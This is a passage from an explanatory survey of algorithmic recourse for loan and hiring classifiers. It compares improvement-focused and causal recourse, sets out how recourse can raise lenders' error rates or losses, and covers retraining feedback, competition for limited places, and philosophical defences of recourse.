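Causal recourse still aims only to change the classifier's decision. The applicant in the example would also pass with savings of 10. She could put aside another $5,000 over a few years, or borrow it from her brother for the week when the bank checks her account. Either way, she scores 60. Real savings would help her keep up the payments in a bad month, but the borrowed money leaves her with a debt to her brother, so she is no more likely to repay the bank than before.

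König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the decision acceptance and a change in the outcome that the classifier predicts improvement. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is as likely to have Covid as before. Their method looks for the easiest action a that satisfies

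P(Y = 1 after action a, given the person's present data) ≥ γ

For a loan, Y = 1 means that the person repays, and γ is a probability that the analyst chooses, such as 95%. Causal recourse uses the classifier's decision in place of Y. Changing a feature that predicts repayment but doesn't cause it cannot affect Y, so the improvement-focused method recommends only changes to causes of repayment.

Improvement also leads to acceptance if the bank's scores remain accurate for people who have followed the advice. Suppose their scores average γ and the bank approves scores above t. Refused people then score at most t and approved people at most 1, so the share approved must be at least

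(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90%.

König and colleagues tested the improvement-focused method on four wholly or partly simulated datasets, for which they knew the true effect of every action. In three of them, people could easily change a sign of the outcome without changing the outcome itself, and counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody's actual outcome. For programmers, both recommended only changes to their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience. Its advice took more effort to follow, but when the researchers fitted another model of similar accuracy to the same data, that advice nearly always still led to the desired decision, while the other methods' advice usually didn't.

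In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome. Causal recourse did lead to improvement there, but only about half of the people who followed it achieved the good outcome, because its target is a predicted probability of only 50%.

The weakness of the improvement-focused method is that it needs either a full structural causal model or a correct diagram of which features affect which, with no hidden common causes. König and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is rarely available, and their experiments assumed it was correct. For example, a bank may know that people with savings accounts repay more often, but not whether the account helps them repay or whether careful people tend to open one.

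### Why an accurate lender makes more mistakes

Advice that makes people more likely to repay can still increase a lender's error rate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove this for the best possible classifier, which approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50%. Suppose it refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance of repaying. About ten of them would have repaid, so it makes about ten mistakes. If all 100 then make the smallest change that gets them approved, each has a 50% chance of repaying, and about 50 of the approvals are mistakes.

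| | Would repay | Would default | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse, all refused | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Recourse, chance of repaying rises | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Recourse, chance of repaying unchanged | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The smallest change that reverses a refusal moves people just to the decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is exactly 50%. The bank was right to refuse nine in ten of these people, but if the change improves their chance of repaying, it is right to lend to only half of them at the boundary. If the change affects only a sign of creditworthiness and not the chance of repaying, nine in ten still default. In a simulation of two groups with bell-shaped distributions, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% when people's chances improved, and it would have risen to 50% if they hadn't.

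For an imperfect classifier, the effect on the error rate depends on who follows the advice. If the changes don't affect repayment, the error rate stays the same or rises exactly when at least half of the refused people who follow the advice would have defaulted. If the changes do affect repayment, the error rate stays the same or rises when this share is at least 50% + ε, where ε is the largest gap between 50% and the true chance of repaying at the decision boundary.

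Following the advice therefore lowers the error rate mostly when the classifier is poor. Fokkema and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to data arranged in two rings, one inside the other, which no straight line can separate. Many people who moved to the regression's boundary landed in the middle of the favourable ring, and the error rate fell from 52% to 36%. On the census data, the error rate rose for most combinations of classifier and method, but for one set of boosted trees it fell from 15% to 5%. The researchers had no record of what people did after following the advice, so they simulated the outcomes with a second model.

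The error rate is also a poor measure of harm. In the middle row of the table, 50 people repay their loans and 50 default. If a repaid loan earns the bank as much as a default costs, the bank breaks even, just as it did when it refused all 100. It makes more mistakes but loses no money, though the 50 people who default may be worse off than if it had refused them.

When a default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns, the error rate can fall while the bank loses money. In the last section's example, the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, so it should approve only people with at least an 86% chance of repaying. Suppose 100 refused people with a 70% chance of repaying get approved by changing something that predicts repayment but doesn't affect it. Wrong decisions fall from 70 to 30, but the bank loses $110,000. An auditor should therefore ask for expected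 defaults and losses as well as the error rate.

A bank that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its threshold in advance. Suppose it approves people with at least 200 points, and everyone within 20 points of the threshold will make the changes needed to reach it. If the bank raises the threshold to 220, the same people get loans as before, but those with 200 to 219 points first have to raise their scores to 220. Fokkema and colleagues show that this leaves the error rate unchanged if the changes don't affect repayment, so the effort is wasted. If the changes do make people more likely to repay, the error rate will usually fall.

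They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and so not suitable for broad adoption. That goes too far, because the harm in their main theorem comes from advice that stops at the boundary. A bank could set the target where 95% of people repay, as the improvement-focused method does, although fewer people would reach it. Among summaries, GLOBE-CE is the most exposed to this harm because it leaves everyone close to the boundary. The extra effort that a fixed AReS rule requires of some people may prevent defaults if the feature they change affects repayment.

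### When many people follow the same advice

Recourse advice can itself cause a model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* describes a company that screens software engineers and has found that skilled ones are active on GitHub. The company tells rejected applicants to be more active, and many of them install a tool that posts a change every day. When the company retrains its model, activity no longer indicates skill, so the new model gives it no weight and rejects those applicants again.

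The researchers tested this with data on college students' first-year grades. They retrained the model on a mixture of old data and data from people who had followed its advice. Among those people, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse but didn't change for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had deliberately made the sign of a good outcome easier to change than its cause, so the experiment shows that such advice can fail badly but doesn't measure how often it will.

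Changing a real cause does not always prevent the problem. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the company accepts all of them. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people work less independently, so only 18% of them become qualified if they get a degree. Suppose the company retrains on 800 original applicants, 400 of them with a degree, and 200 rejected people who have since earned one. Of the 600 people with degrees, 220 + 36 = 256 (43%) are qualified, so the new model rejects all 600, including those who had a degree from the start. The researchers prove that this cannot happen under certain assumptions, for example if the unrecorded influences on a person change at random before they reapply.

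Advice can fail when many people follow it, even if the bank keeps its scoring model. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies lenders and universities that can accept only a fixed share of applicants. Suppose a bank has 40 loans for 100 applicants and gives them to the people with the highest scores. If 20 refused people raise their scores exactly to the old threshold, 60 people meet it, but there are still only 40 loans. The original 40 still score at least as high, so apart from ties none of the 20 gets a loan. In tests on four real and two simulated datasets, following advice to reach the old threshold took effort but barely increased the share of refused people who were accepted.

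People can succeed by aiming higher, but each success then takes a place from somebody else. Jabbari compared one common target with personal targets and found that the common target often gave a better trade-off between effort and acceptance when only a modest share of refused people needed to succeed. Personal targets got the most people accepted but often required nearly the maximum effort allowed. Advising only some people also helped. On one simulated dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target instead raised average effort by half, but raised acceptance only from 13.9% to 14.4%.

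A bank that publishes a rule cannot choose who follows it, but choosing who gets advice can itself create bias. On the Adult data, Jabbari's program gave advice to 84% of the men who could reach the old threshold and 67% of the women, because it was not designed to treat groups equally. An auditor who looked only at the recommended changes would miss this gap. Competition matters less for a bank that can lend to everyone who qualifies. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) finds that when resources are limited, competition can leave people in fixed strata with little chance of moving up.

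A lender can try to allow for these responses when it trains its model. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat advice and retraining as a loop and look for a stable model. A model is stable if the lender would get it again by retraining after people had responded. They tested this on partly simulated loan data and on records of credit card customers in Taiwan. The more strongly people responded, the worse an ordinary model did compared with a stable one. On the loan data, full retraining never reached a stable model when responses were strong, so an applicant would have faced a new target each time the lender retrained. Smaller updates moved steadily towards a stable model. As in the other studies, the responses were simulated.

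### The case for recourse regardless of accuracy

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, defend recourse for reasons unrelated to a lender's error rate. They describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal upsets the whole plan. People can make such plans only if they trust that they will have some way to reverse a bad decision. Recourse is therefore valuable even to people who never use it, much as a friend is valuable partly because he would help if things went wrong. They also argue from dignity, which they take to involve the ability to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life.

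If they are right, a bank cannot justify withholding recourse just by showing that recourse leads to more mistakes. But they never weigh recourse directly against accuracy, and their argument is weaker when the advice leads to a loan that the person can't repay, because a default can upset a life plan more than a refusal would. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes judging recourse by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are actually able to do and be, and approval alone would hardly count as success by that standard either.

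Venkatasubramanian and Alfano do not condemn every attempt to change a mere sign. For example, an African-American job-seeker may change their name so that an employer takes their CV seriously. This deception may be justified, because the name has nothing to do with the job and the classifier should not have used it. The applicant who borrows from her brother has a weaker excuse, because savings do affect whether she can repay.

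Like Rawal and colleagues, they want lenders to honour past advice. König and colleagues object that if following the advice doesn't make applicants more likely to repay, such a guarantee is "a binding commitment to misclassification". The two positions are compatible if lenders promise approval only for changes that do. These changes are often harder, though, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think some are too burdensome to recommend. A person who is told to do something unreasonable may blame herself for failing. They would instead tell her plainly that even the easiest option is probably too hard, and count how often this happens, since a high number would be a sign that deeper reform is needed.

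### Repayment in a recourse summary

If a bank's letter gives one applicant the idea of borrowing from her brother, the bank risks one bad loan, but a published rule gives that idea to everyone who reads it. The scores described in the earlier sections (coverage, recourse accuracy and recourse loss) wouldn't reveal this problem, because they don't depend on whether anyone repays. The cost measures can make it worse, since a search for low-cost rules will tend to pick whatever is easiest to change, which is often only a sign that someone will repay and not a cause of repayment.

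Suppose one rule tells people to pay off card debt and another tells them to borrow savings for a week. Each applies to 50 people and gets 45 of them approved, so both have a rule accuracy of 90%. Assume the same profit and loss per loan as before. If 40 of the 45 repay under the first rule and 27 under the second, the bank gains $10,000 from the first and loses $81,000 from the second.

A bank that wanted to print a repayment rate beside each rule could give the rule to a randomly chosen half of the refused applicants, then compare how many people in each half get a loan and how many of those borrowers repay. This would be better than looking up how often people who already meet the target repay, because people who reach it by following the advice may differ from them. The bank would have to wait until the loans ended, and either keep its model fixed or account for any changes.

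Until it has such figures, the bank can at least ask why the change in each rule should help someone repay. In the German Credit summary, the reason is obvious for a skilled job but much less clear for marriage. A guarantor doesn't change the borrower's income but gives the bank someone else to collect from, which can reduce the loss even if the borrower is no more likely to repay.

An auditor would want to see the rules that change only the signs of risk and not the risk itself, because they show how applicants can fool the model. The bank has good reason to leave these rules out of any summary it publishes. But the model would still use those signs, and an American bank would still have to name one in a refusal letter if it was a principal reason for the refusal. Removing the feature from the model would solve this but could make the model less accurate, since features that people can easily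 manipulate are sometimes among the best predictors.
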